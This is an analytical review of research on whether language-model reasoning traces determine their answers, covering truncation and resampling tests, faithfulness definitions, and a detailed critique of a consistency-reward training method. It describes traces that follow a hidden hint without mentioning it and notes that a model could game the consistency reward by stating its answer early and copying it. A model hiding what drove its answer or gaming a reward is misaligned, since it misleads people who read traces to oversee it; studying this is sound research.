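# Whether reasoning traces determine final answers: resampling tests and consistency training

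## What it means for a reasoning trace to determine an answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers and outside researchers read traces to see how a model arrived at an answer, and several proposals for supervising AI systems rely on this practice. Reading a trace is informative only if the trace and the answer are connected. One way to test this is to cut the trace at some point, let the model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the original answer. Some training methods now reward a model for reaching the original answer again.

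A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore lead to many traces, and the same trace can lead to more than one answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that, because of this randomness, a single trace is not enough to support causal claims, and that researchers should study the distribution it came from.

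The quantity of interest is p(a | q, r_t), the probability that the model ends in answer a given the question q and the partial trace r_t. The truncation fraction t is the share of the trace that is kept, so at t = 0.8 the model is given the first 80%. Suppose a model answers B 55% of the time from the question alone and 97% of the time with 80% of a certain trace added. That trace has moved the model towards B. If the model had also answered B 97% of the time at t = 0, the 97% at t = 0.8 would be no evidence that the trace had any effect.

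Trace–answer consistency is how reliably one trace yields one answer. Self-consistency, by contrast, is a method for raising accuracy that samples many separate traces for a question and takes the majority answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* that the answer at the end of each of those traces is one draw from a distribution. An answer's expected share of the vote equals the mean of p(a | q, r) over all complete traces r, so a nearly unanimous vote implies that most traces lead firmly to the same answer. The converse does not hold, because five traces may each lead almost certainly to a different answer. Trace–answer consistency and agreement in the vote can also both be perfect when the answer is wrong.

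### Sufficiency, causal dependence and faithfulness

"The trace determines the answer" can mean that the answer is predictable from the trace, that the answer would change if the trace changed, or that the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence of another.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a trace C sufficient for the answer A when the answer is predictable from the trace, meaning that the entropy H(A | C) is low. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. They estimate it with a separate reference model to test whether the trace is informative to an outside observer. Resampling tests are easier to pass because the model sees the question as well as the trace. For example, a model may give the answer suggested by a misleading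 hint in the prompt, while its trace never mentions the hint and looks much as it would have without it. Resampling from that trace with the hint still in the prompt may return the hinted answer every time, even though the trace carries no information that favours that answer.

Reading a transcript is not enough to establish causal dependence, which requires altering or removing text in the trace and observing what happens to the answer. Faithfulness is harder to establish because it requires comparing the text with an internal process that nobody observes directly.

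A trace can be sufficient to predict an answer even if the answer does not causally depend on it. Suppose a model that already knows the answer to 7 × 8 writes that 7 × 2 is 14 and 14 × 4 is 56. Anyone could predict the answer from that text, but if the 14 is changed to 15, the model still answers 56. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of experiment at scale. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, altered one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 94.5% of continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and only 3.9% followed the error to a wrong answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 40.9% followed it to a wrong answer. The split between silent recovery and open correction changed greatly with the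 wording of the instructions to the model that classified the continuations, but the share of wrong answers did not. Recovery from one altered step does not show that the answer is independent of the whole trace, because the model may depend on the rest of the trace or on some other step.

The answer can also depend on the trace without being predictable from it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, on eight prompts where it said yes 46.3% of the time on average. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified lowered the chance of a yes. Such a sentence has a causal effect on the answer, but if the trace is cut just after it, the model may still answer either way.

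A trace can influence the answer without being faithful, and this case matters most for anyone who reads traces as explanations. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues collected 40 traces in which a model had followed a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" but never mentioned it. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, then sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. A test of causal dependence would count these traces as influential because the text itself made the hinted answer more likely, even though the traces omitted the hint that had biased them.

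If a faithful trace is one that reflects the computation behind the answer, faithfulness requires neither of the other two properties. A model that retrieves a fact from memory and writes "I recall that the capital of Australia is Canberra" has given an accurate report, even if deleting the sentence changes nothing. A model that writes "B and C look equally good, so I will guess" may also be reporting accurately, but resampling will return its first answer only about half the time, so any score based on agreement will give that accurate trace a lower score. Jia and colleagues would not call the Canberra trace faithful, because their definition requires the answer to depend causally on the trace. It also requires sufficiency and completeness, where completeness means that the prompt should add almost no information about the answer once the trace is known.

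A correct answer does not show when the model settled on it or whether the model relied on the steps that logically support it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine open-weight models and reports that the answer often appears in the text at a different point from where internal signals indicate that the model has settled on it, most commonly because the trace continues after those signals appear. A trace can therefore raise accuracy and still give a misleading picture of when the answer was formed. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare how strongly the model relies on each earlier step with which earlier steps logically support the later one. A mismatch between the two at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct.

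The field's terminology does not keep these distinctions. One metric in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes, so it measures causal dependence. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a trajectory "unfaithful" if it reaches the correct option after faulty reasoning, so there the word refers to the correctness of the reasoning.

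### The first truncation tests

Truncation as a test of reasoning traces dates back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They truncated each trace to no sentences, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. Each time, they had the model answer immediately from what remained and recorded whether it chose the same option as it had after the full trace.

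Their main finding was that tasks differed widely in how often the trace changed the answer. It did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of grade-school science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. They summarized the results for each task as an area over the curve, which is zero if cutting the trace short never changes the answer and grows with the share of early cuts that do change it. The area ranged from 0.02 on ARC Easy to 0.44 on AQuA. It had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, writing a trace raised accuracy by about one percentage point, yet the task had the second-highest area, 0.26.

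A second experiment, which inserted a mistake into one sentence of the trace and let the model write the rest, ranked the tasks in almost the same order as the first. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that a model relies on its trace when it cannot do the task without one.

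Lanham and colleagues interpreted a low rate of change as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which is text written after the conclusion was settled. They cautioned that a trace does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it, and that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful. They could not independently observe the model's internal process, and they offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. Their percentages come from a model that wrote a few sentences of reasoning when asked, and may not hold for models trained with reinforcement learning to write long traces.

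### The choices in every test

Every later test varies the same few settings. These settings affect how to interpret the reproduction rate, which is the share of resampled continuations that end in the original answer.

Where a trace is cut affects what the test measures. Lanham and colleagues observed that the last steps of a trace almost always state the answer, so a cut after that statement mostly measures whether the model can copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, therefore recommends checking where a trace states its answer and adding a control in which the model sees only the question. Without that control, the test can't distinguish a model that didn't need the trace from one whose trace determined the answer.

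After the cut, the model may either reason further or have to answer at once. If it reasons further, p(a | q, r_t) averages over every way s in which the trace could go on:

p(a | q, r_t) = Σ_s p(s | q, r_t) · p(a | q, r_t, s)

In forced answering, the experimenter closes the trace and takes the model's next answer, instead of summing over possible continuations. This can give very different results from letting the model continue. If a calculation is cut one line before the end, a model that may continue will finish it, while a model that must answer immediately may guess. When further reasoning is allowed, a high reproduction rate after an early cut may only mean that the model solved the problem again. At t = 0, none of the trace is left, so the reproduction rate with further reasoning is the original answer's share in a self-consistency vote. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) lets the model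 continue reasoning from intermediate points of one trace. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, force an answer after each sentence and report that on about half of their multiple-choice questions, the answer never changes from the empty trace to the full one.

Temperature controls how random each draw is. The model assigns every candidate token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always picks the more likely answer, so the reproduction rate can only be 0 or 1, even when the two probabilities at T = 1 are close.

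| Study | Text the model receives | What it does next | Temperature | Answers per cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Trace cut after each sentence | Answers at once | 0.8 for the traces | Probabilities of all options |
| Datta and colleagues | Trace cut after each sentence | Answers at once | 0.6 | Likeliest option, for multiple choice |
| Macar and colleagues, hint experiment | Trace cut after each sentence, hint removed | Reasons further | 0.7 | 100 |
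| Garcia | Whole trace, one third of it corrupted | Answers | 0 | 1 |

How much a result can be trusted depends on the number of resamples. Suppose a trace yields its usual answer with probability 0.9, which most people would call reliable. Four independent resamples all give that answer with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of the time at least one differs and the trace looks unstable. Four matching answers don't establish much either. A trace with probability 0.5 would produce them 6% of the time, and the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is only 0.47. At a true rate of 0.9, increasing the number of resamples from four to 100 reduces the standard error from 0.15 to 0.03, but requires 25 times as many resamples at every point where the trace is cut.

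For short answers, researchers can avoid some of this noise by reading the model's probabilities directly. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of removing step i and everything after it as log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r_1, …, r_{i−1}). With natural logarithms, a drop in the answer's probability from 0.97 to 0.90 gives 0.07, and a drop from 0.97 to 0.10 gives 2.27.

### Outcome rewards and groups of rollouts

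The same measurements can serve as training signals. A common way to train reasoning models is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model writes a complete trace and answer, called a rollout, and a program awards 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To judge whether a reward is good for that question, the trainer samples several rollouts and compares each one's reward with the group's rewards. Training then makes text more likely if it came from a rollout that did better than the group, and less likely if the rollout did worse.

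Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied to language models in *Back to Basics* (2024), subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts and does not divide. If one of four rollouts is correct, GRPO gives it about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, while RLOO gives +1 and about −0.33. Leaving a rollout out of its own average only rescales its difference from the mean, here by 4/3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore predicts that switching between the two methods will change little.

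Neither method scores the reasoning. A rollout that guesses the right option after a muddled argument gets the same reward of 1 as one that works the problem out, and with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues add a consistency reward for agreement among answers resampled from a truncated trace, assuming that correct reasoning leads to one answer and faulty reasoning to several. ("Consistency training" also refers to a different practice, training a model to respond alike to reworded prompts.) The consistency reward has the most influence when every rollout in a group gets the same outcome reward. If all four rollouts are correct, for example, each outcome reward equals the group average, so the question would contribute nothing to training without the consistency reward. With it, agreement alone determines which of the four traces the model becomes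 more likely to write.

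## Self-Consistency Sampling, a training reward built on truncation

Wang and colleagues add a consistency reward to the outcome reward as part of a method they call Self-Consistency Sampling (SCS). Despite its name, SCS involves no majority vote. It trains multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about pictures and diagrams.

### Lucky guesses in multiple-choice training

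To see how lucky guesses affect training, Wang and colleagues trained a model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Training raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points when the model had to produce the answer, but by only 5.6 points when it chose from a list of options. They attribute the difference to faulty reasoning that reached the right option by chance and so earned full reward.

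Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Suppose a model solves a share u of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score is u + (1 − u)/4, so each point of real improvement adds 0.75 points to the score. If the tests used the same format as the training, a real gain of 12.0 points would appear as 9.0 on multiple choice. Scoring would then explain 3.0 of the 6.4 points, and the other 3.4 would come from rewarded guesses or something else about the format.

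Blind guessing is also only one way for faulty reasoning to reach the right option. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability of this as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option in spite of its faulty reasoning, for example because the wrong options are easy to rule out. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on outcomes that a program can check.) With four options, λ = 0.2 and s = 0.9, the probability is 0.77, against 0.25 for pure guessing. Resampling can expose a guess, because the choice will often change from one continuation to the next. It is much worse at exposing elimination, because a model that has ruled out three implausible options will usually rule them out again.

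Elimination measurably harms training. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option versions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and then tested them with ten options. Although a blind guess succeeds half the time in every two-option version, Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% when the wrong option in each training question was the one it was least likely to choose, and 47.0% when it was the one it was most likely to choose. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and 53.2%.

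### The assumptions behind the reward

Wang and colleagues picture all the ways of reasoning about a question as a tree, in which each path is a trace, or "trajectory" in their terms. They assume that:

- exactly one trajectory in the tree is correct;
- every trajectory ends at one of the answer options;
- a correct trajectory must reach the correct option, while an incorrect one may reach either the correct option or a wrong one.

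The paper defends the claim that each problem has only one correct reasoning trace by saying that most problems have a unique solution. But a problem with one answer can have several valid derivations, as many geometry problems do. The reward would work just as well with many correct traces, as long as each led reliably to the correct option.

The assumption that every trace ends in an option usually causes no problems, but it fails when a response exceeds the length limit (3,000 tokens in these experiments) or never names an option. The published algorithm has no rule for these cases.

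Most of the argument depends on the assumption that correct reasoning leads to the correct option. The assumption is stated for complete traces, but the method scores truncated ones, and a model that gets the first 40% of a solution right may still finish it incorrectly. The authors tested the assumption by regenerating only the final answer after an otherwise complete trace, so their test does not cover the truncated traces used in training.

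The assumption that a faulty trace *may* reach several options is also too weak for the method, because it doesn't mean that the trace will. If a model misreads an angle as 40° instead of 50° early in the trace and then calculates correctly, every continuation may reach the same option.

### From a trace to a reward

For each question, the training program does the following:

1. It samples a complete trace and answer at temperature 1 and checks whether the answer is correct and in the required format.
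2. It keeps the first part of the trace, up to the truncation fraction k.
3. It adds random noise to the image, drawing a new noise strength for each continuation.
4. It has the model continue from the kept text with the noisy image, and records the option that the model chooses.
5. After m continuations, it counts the distinct options among them, |A|.
6. It adds a consistency reward to the rewards for accuracy and format, and uses the total to update the model.

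The consistency reward is

r_con = c(N − |A|)/N

where N is the number of options and c sets the strength of the reward. With four options, the reward is 0.75c if all continuations agree, 0.5c if they give two different answers, 0.25c for three and zero for four. It takes no account of how the continuations divide, so a split of three against one earns the same as a split of two against two.

The update makes the original response more or less likely, and the continuations are used only to score that response. The program leaves the original answer out of A, so the reward measures whether the continuations agree with each other, which differs slightly from the reproduction rate. If a trace reached the right option by luck and all four continuations chose the same wrong option, the trace would still earn the full accuracy and consistency rewards.

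Wang and colleagues print the formula in more than one form. Their algorithm gives it as N − |A|, without dividing by N or multiplying by c. They also use N inconsistently. In the derivation it is the number of answer options, while in the algorithm it is both the number of resamples and the size of the dataset. With four options and four resamples, the first two definitions give the same reward. With four options and eight resamples, the reward for full agreement is 0.75c if N is the number of options and 0.875c if N is the number of resamples.

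These differences would hardly matter if c were known, since it could absorb them, but Wang and colleagues do not report its value. The balance between agreement and correctness depends on c. Leaving format aside, suppose a correct answer earns 1. If c is above 4/3, a wrong answer whose continuations all agree earns more than a correct answer whose continuations name four different options. Taken literally, the line in the algorithm would give 3 for full agreement and 1 for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues released their training code in October 2025, where readers can check the exact reward.

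The case for the method is that faulty traces produce more distinct answers on average. To calculate how many, Wang and colleagues suppose that each of M continuations chooses the correct option with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among the N − 1 wrong ones. An option with probability x appears at least once in M independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − x)^M. Adding these probabilities over all options gives the expected number of distinct answers:

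E|A| = 1 − (1 − p)^M + (N − 1)[1 − (1 − (1 − p)/(N − 1))^M]

For four options and four continuations, this gives:

| Probability of the correct option, p | Expected distinct answers | Expected consistency reward | Chance that all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (blind guessing) | 2.73 | 0.32c | 2% |
| 0.7 | 2.02 | 0.49c | 24% |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 0.65c | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75c | 100% |

The reward separates blind guessing from certainty fairly well, but it is less good at separating faulty reasoning from certainty when that reasoning favours one option. In the elimination example above, where a faulty trace reaches the correct option with probability 0.77, the expected number of distinct answers is 1.82 and the expected reward is 0.55c, which is closer to the reward for certainty than to the reward for guessing. The formula also assumes, optimistically, that errors are spread evenly across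 the wrong options. If p is 0.7 and all the errors fall on a single wrong option, the expected count drops from 2.02 to 1.75. A trace that leads to that wrong option 90% of the time and to the correct one 10% of the time receives more agreement reward than a trace that leads to the correct option 70% of the time.

The effect of the reward also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose that four rollouts for one question are all correct, and that their continuations give 1, 1, 2 and 3 distinct answers. Under RLOO, the resulting scores are +0.25c, +0.25c, −0.08c and −0.42c, so a small c has only a small effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here comes entirely from the consistency reward, so c cancels and the scores are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51 for any positive c. c also cancels when every rollout is wrong, and training then favours the wrong traces whose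 continuations agree most.

### Effects on accuracy

The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it with and without SCS on about 16,000 multiple-choice questions from Geometry3K, ScienceQA (school science) and M³CoT (general reasoning about images). They used RLOO, GRPO, REINFORCE++, which adds stabilizing techniques such as reward clipping to the older REINFORCE algorithm, and a variant called REINFORCE++-baseline. They averaged the model's accuracy over six benchmarks: ScienceQA, M³CoT, the multi-subject test MMMU, and the mathematics tests We-Math, MathVerse and MathVision. Before this training, the model averaged 54.9%.

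| Training algorithm | Plain | With SCS | Gain | Gain without ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8 | 65.5 | +7.7 | +6.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9 | 62.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3 | 63.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| GRPO | 63.6 | 64.5 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

SCS raised average accuracy under every algorithm. With RLOO, it also raised the average on two other models, by 3.2 points on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and by 1.6 on InternVL3-8B. SCS did not improve results on every benchmark, although the authors write that every SCS variant beats its plain counterpart on all tasks. With REINFORCE++, for example, SCS lowered accuracy on M³CoT and MMMU, and nearly all of the average gain came from ScienceQA.

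Much of the 7.7-point gain reported in the abstract comes from a weak comparison run. Before any training, the model scored 73.7 on ScienceQA. Plain RLOO lowered that to 53.9, and RLOO with SCS ended at 68.8, still below the starting score. SCS may have prevented some of the damage that plain RLOO did, which would be useful, but the 14.9-point difference between the two runs is not a gain over a sound baseline.

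The fall is odd because ScienceQA was part of the training data. The rise on We-Math under plain RLOO, from 62.5 to 86.4, is also odd. Swapped columns for the trained Qwen models would explain both. InternVL3-8B's scores, above 92 on ScienceQA and below 65 on We-Math, fit that explanation, but nothing in the paper confirms it. A swap would leave the six-benchmark averages unchanged.

Those averages also suggest that something went wrong with plain RLOO. It finished 5.8 points below plain GRPO, although the two methods differ mainly in how they scale the rewards. The GRPO runs included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model and the RLOO runs did not, but REINFORCE++-baseline also had no such penalty and reached 61.3. A developer free to choose the algorithm would compare the best result with SCS (65.5) to the best without it (63.6), a difference of 1.9 points.

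Wang and colleagues trained each SCS version three times. The three RLOO runs with SCS averaged 65.1, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.0, so the final score is fairly stable. The paper reports no repeats of the runs without SCS, so we can't tell how often RLOO alone would end as low as 57.8, or whether the 0.9-point difference under GRPO is larger than the usual variation between runs.

Checkpoint selection adds another uncertainty. The authors saved the model every 10 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest average score, apparently on the same benchmarks they report. This raises the scores of both the plain and the SCS runs. SCS had a further advantage because it has two settings to tune that plain training lacks, the truncation fraction and the number of continuations. Under GRPO, six combinations of these settings scored between 63.2 and 64.5, with an average of 64.0. Plain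 GRPO scored 63.6, so the average gain across the six was about 0.4 points, and the reported gain of 0.9 comes from the best combination.

### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. With RLOO, truncation and resampling alone raised the average by 5.2 points, image noise alone raised it by 5.0, and the two together raised it by 7.7.

The noise-only result complicates the explanation of why SCS works. Without truncation, the continuations presumably share no part of the original trace, so the reward measures agreement between whole responses to slightly different images. This is closer to agreement in a self-consistency vote than to trace–answer consistency, yet it produced almost the same gain. The benefit may therefore come from rewarding stable answers in general, rather than from the link between a particular trace and its answer.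 Both ablations are compared with the weak RLOO baseline, so many other changes to the reward might have helped about as much.

The best truncation fraction varied. With RLOO, the score rose as k went from 0.1 to 0.8 and fell beyond that, and four continuations worked better than two or more than four. Wang and colleagues reason that a cut near the end leaves too little room for the continuations to differ, while an early cut makes the reward less effective. The other algorithms do not follow one pattern:

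- GRPO did best at k = 0.4, with six continuations (the authors' list of settings gives eight, which scored 64.2 in the ablation).
- REINFORCE++ did best at k = 0.8 with eight continuations, but with four continuations 0.8 was the worst of the three fractions tried and 0.4 the best.
- REINFORCE++-baseline scored 63.0 at both k = 0.2 and k = 0.8 with four continuations.

With a cut at 0.2, the model has to write most of the solution again, while a cut at 0.8 mostly tests whether it will finish the solution the same way. If the reward worked by detecting faulty traces, where to cut would probably have mattered more than it did for REINFORCE++-baseline.

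The position of a fixed cut also doesn't depend on where the reasoning went wrong. If the mistake comes before the cut, every continuation inherits it. If it comes after, the continuations may all avoid it and agree on the correct option, so the faulty original earns the full bonus. FaithRL, the method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), instead uses a separate model to check each sentence against the source material, cuts the trace where it detects an unsupported sentence, and resamples from the supported sentences before it. Unlike SCS, this requires a reliable checker.

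A model can also earn the consistency reward without reasoning any better, by stating its answer before the truncation point and then copying it. Wang and colleagues do not report where in the traces the answer first appears, or whether that position changed during training.

### Faulty reasoning among correct answers

Accuracy alone can't show whether SCS reduces lucky guesses, so Wang and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind correct answers. For each benchmark, they took 100 correct answers from the model before SCS training and 100 from the model after it, and compared the reasoning by hand with published solutions. The average number of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 25.0 to 21.2 per 100. When o3-mini judged the same traces, the average fell from 22.0 to 19.0, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them, it fell from 23.0 to 19.7. MathVision had by far the most faulty traces,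 with 64 before training and 56 after it by human count.

Over all six benchmarks, the human count of faulty traces fell modestly, from 150 in 600 to 127 in 600. If the samples are independent, equal true rates would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The agreement between the three judges doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all rated the same samples.

The counts also cover only correct answers, and the trained model has more of those. Multiplying each benchmark's accuracy by its share of faulty traces gives the proportion of all questions that the model answered correctly after faulty reasoning. If the trained model is the RLOO version, training did not reduce that proportion, which was about 10.8% before and 11.4% after. Correct answers with sound reasoning rose from about 44% of questions to 54%.

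A larger gap in the evidence is that the comparison is with the untrained model, so it does not separate the effect of the consistency reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. A comparison with plain training might have been more favourable to SCS. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen vision-language model (VLM) with GRPO and an outcome reward. Accuracy rose, but the final answer matched the conclusion of the trace less often as training went on. If plain training also made reasoning worse in the SCS experiments, keeping the share of faulty traces slightly below its starting level would be a larger achievement than it looks. However, the share of faulty traces is a different measure from the match between trace and answer, since a trace can be wrong throughout and still match its answer.

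Zhao and colleagues also found that directly rewarding agreement between the trace and the answer could restore that agreement. When they combined this reward with misleading captions and reasoning in the training data, training became unstable and the model risked settling on shortcuts. SCS combines its reward with image noise and shows no such collapse in the reported scores, but image noise is a much milder disturbance than text supporting a wrong answer.

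### The cost of resampling

SCS increased training time by 38%, from 12.5 to 17.2 hours on eight graphics processors, in a test by Wang and colleagues, whose abstract describes the extra computation as negligible. The test used RLOO with four continuations from a cut at 0.8, one of the settings that need less computation. Each continuation generates only about the last fifth of a trace, so the four add roughly 0.8 traces' worth of text to each rollout. The listed GRPO setting, with eight continuations from a cut at 0.4, adds about 4.8 traces' worth. Wang and colleagues give no timing for that setting, and they do not compare SCS with plain training run for the same number of hours.

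## Regenerating only the final answer

Cutting a trace partway tests both whether the model finishes the reasoning the same way and whether the finished reasoning leads to the same answer. Two studies keep the whole trace and have the model regenerate only the answer, so only the step from finished reasoning to answer can vary. In the notation introduced earlier, they estimate p(a | q, r) for a complete trace r. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls this step draft-to-answer faithfulness and separates it from whether the trace's conclusion depends on the steps before it.

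### Correct traces with the answer removed

Wang and colleagues assumed that correct reasoning leads to the correct option, and tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct before any SCS training. For each of their six benchmarks, they manually selected 100 responses with correct reasoning, removed the final statement of the answer (such as "Answer: A."), and had the model regenerate it four times. Each set of four answers contained an average of 1.0 distinct options on M³CoT, ScienceQA, MathVerse and We-Math, and 1.1 on MathVision and MMMU.

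The formula given earlier for the expected number of distinct answers converts these averages into reproduction rates. Suppose all 100 traces are alike and each returns its usual answer with probability p. With four options and four resamples, the expected count is 1.05 at p = 98.7% and 1.15 at p = 96.2%. An average that rounds to 1.1 therefore means the model returned the usual answer about 96–99% of the time, and one that rounds to 1.0 means it did so more than 98.7% of the time. These figures barely change if all the errors fall on one wrong option.

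However, the traces are probably not all alike. If 90 of 100 traces always gave the same answer and the other ten were split evenly between two options, the average would be 1.09, which also rounds to 1.1. The published figure is therefore consistent with either slight instability in every trace or severe instability in a tenth of them. Wang and colleagues do not give the sampling temperature for this check, and a low temperature would hide close second choices.

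The sample is also narrow. The model answered 24.1% of MathVision questions correctly, and 64 of 100 correct answers had faulty reasoning. So only about 9% of its MathVision responses were both correct and soundly reasoned, and the check provides no evidence about the other 91%.

Wang and colleagues did not repeat the check on faulty traces. If those also averaged 1.0 or 1.1, agreement after a complete trace would not distinguish faulty traces from sound ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to expect this in models that take images. On OK-VQA, a set of picture questions that require outside knowledge, the predicted answer tended to have a higher probability when the trace mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong. In a small experiment, a model reasoned about and answered the same question several times with all its earlier attempts in view, and the probability of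 its answer rose to nearly 1 after one round.

As with other late cuts, the trace may still state its conclusion before the line that Wang and colleagues removed, so that the model only has to copy it. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, measured how much a trace's last line affects accuracy when Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B answer questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. Keeping only the last line left accuracy within 2.0 percentage points of its level with the full trace, while deleting only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. According to *The Cost of Reasoning*, a trace can raise an answer's probability without stating the answer word for word, as long as the reasoning converges on it.

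SCS training cuts the trace at 40% or 80%, often before its conclusion, so the 96–99% rate is closer to a best case than to an estimate of how often a correct trace would lead to the same answer again during training.

Even a correct, complete trace does not always determine the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies models under adversarial pressure to abandon an answer. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its trace was still correct in 50.7% of cases on MT-Consistency, 50.0% on MMLU-Pro and 32% on GSM8K. GSM8K answers are numbers produced by the last step of a calculation, so they are less likely to differ from the trace's conclusion. Wang and colleagues' prompts contained no such pressure, so their result applies to ordinary exam questions.

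### Asking again after any trace

In *TrAC* (Trace-Conditioned Answer Consistency), Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the answer again after both correct and incorrect traces. The aim was to estimate whether a response is correct without generating more traces or using a second model as a judge. They tested six models from the Qwen, Phi and Ministral families on five sets of mathematics problems, for 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The problems range from grade-school questions in GSM8K to competition questions in OlympiadBench and AIME.

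Each test works as follows:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer at temperature 0.7.
2. The experimenters keep the trace, close the model's reasoning section and add the words "The final answer is".
3. The model writes at most 16 more tokens, always choosing the likeliest one (greedy decoding).
4. A program checks whether the new answer is equivalent to the original, without using the correct answer.

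The two answers agreed for 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones. If those rates held for a model that is right 70% of the time, an unchanged answer would be correct 89% of the time and a changed answer 28% of the time.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. The trace correctly derives x − 2 = 8 and x = 10, but the model then answers 8, copied from the intermediate step. When it answers again from the same trace, it gives 10, and the disagreement reveals the mistake. The method is best suited to errors like this one, which occur between the trace and the answer. If the model had miscalculated 24 ÷ 3 as 9 in the trace, it would have derived x = 11 and probably answered 11 both times.

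The 87.6% for correct traces is well below the 96–99% implied by Wang and colleagues' check. Part of the difference probably comes from the answer format. Wang and colleagues' model had to choose a letter, whereas most answers in the TrAC experiments are numbers or formulas. A long formula may not fit in 16 tokens, and a program may fail to match two equivalent expressions.

Random sampling explains little of the disagreement. When Qwen3-8B used greedy decoding for both the original response and the new answer on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the two still agreed only 77.1% of the time. Some of the difference must come from how the experimenters ask for the answer, or from how the program reads and compares the two answers. For example, many reasoning models write a short explanation between the end of the trace and the final answer, and the words added to ask for the answer make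 the model skip that explanation.

Li and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on where the trace and passage appear in the input. They had a model write a trace from an altered passage, then gave it that trace with the original passage and asked for an answer. In one version, they put the trace in the model's own reasoning section, closed that section and let the model answer. In the other, they put the trace in a new user message, with the passage after it. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, 24.0% of answers followed the passage rather than the trace in the first version, compared with 78.0% in the second. The order of the trace and passage explained most of the gap for two of the three models they compared.

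The same trace can therefore have a high or low reproduction rate depending on how the model is prompted. Yu and colleagues used a procedure similar to the version that places the trace in the model's own reasoning section, where models followed the trace most. They found that three equivalent wordings of "The final answer is" gave similar results, but they did not try moving the trace to a user message.

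### How much the trace contributes

Agreement might only mean that the question was easy enough to answer without the trace. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the test without the trace and with a shuffled trace, apparently one written for another question.

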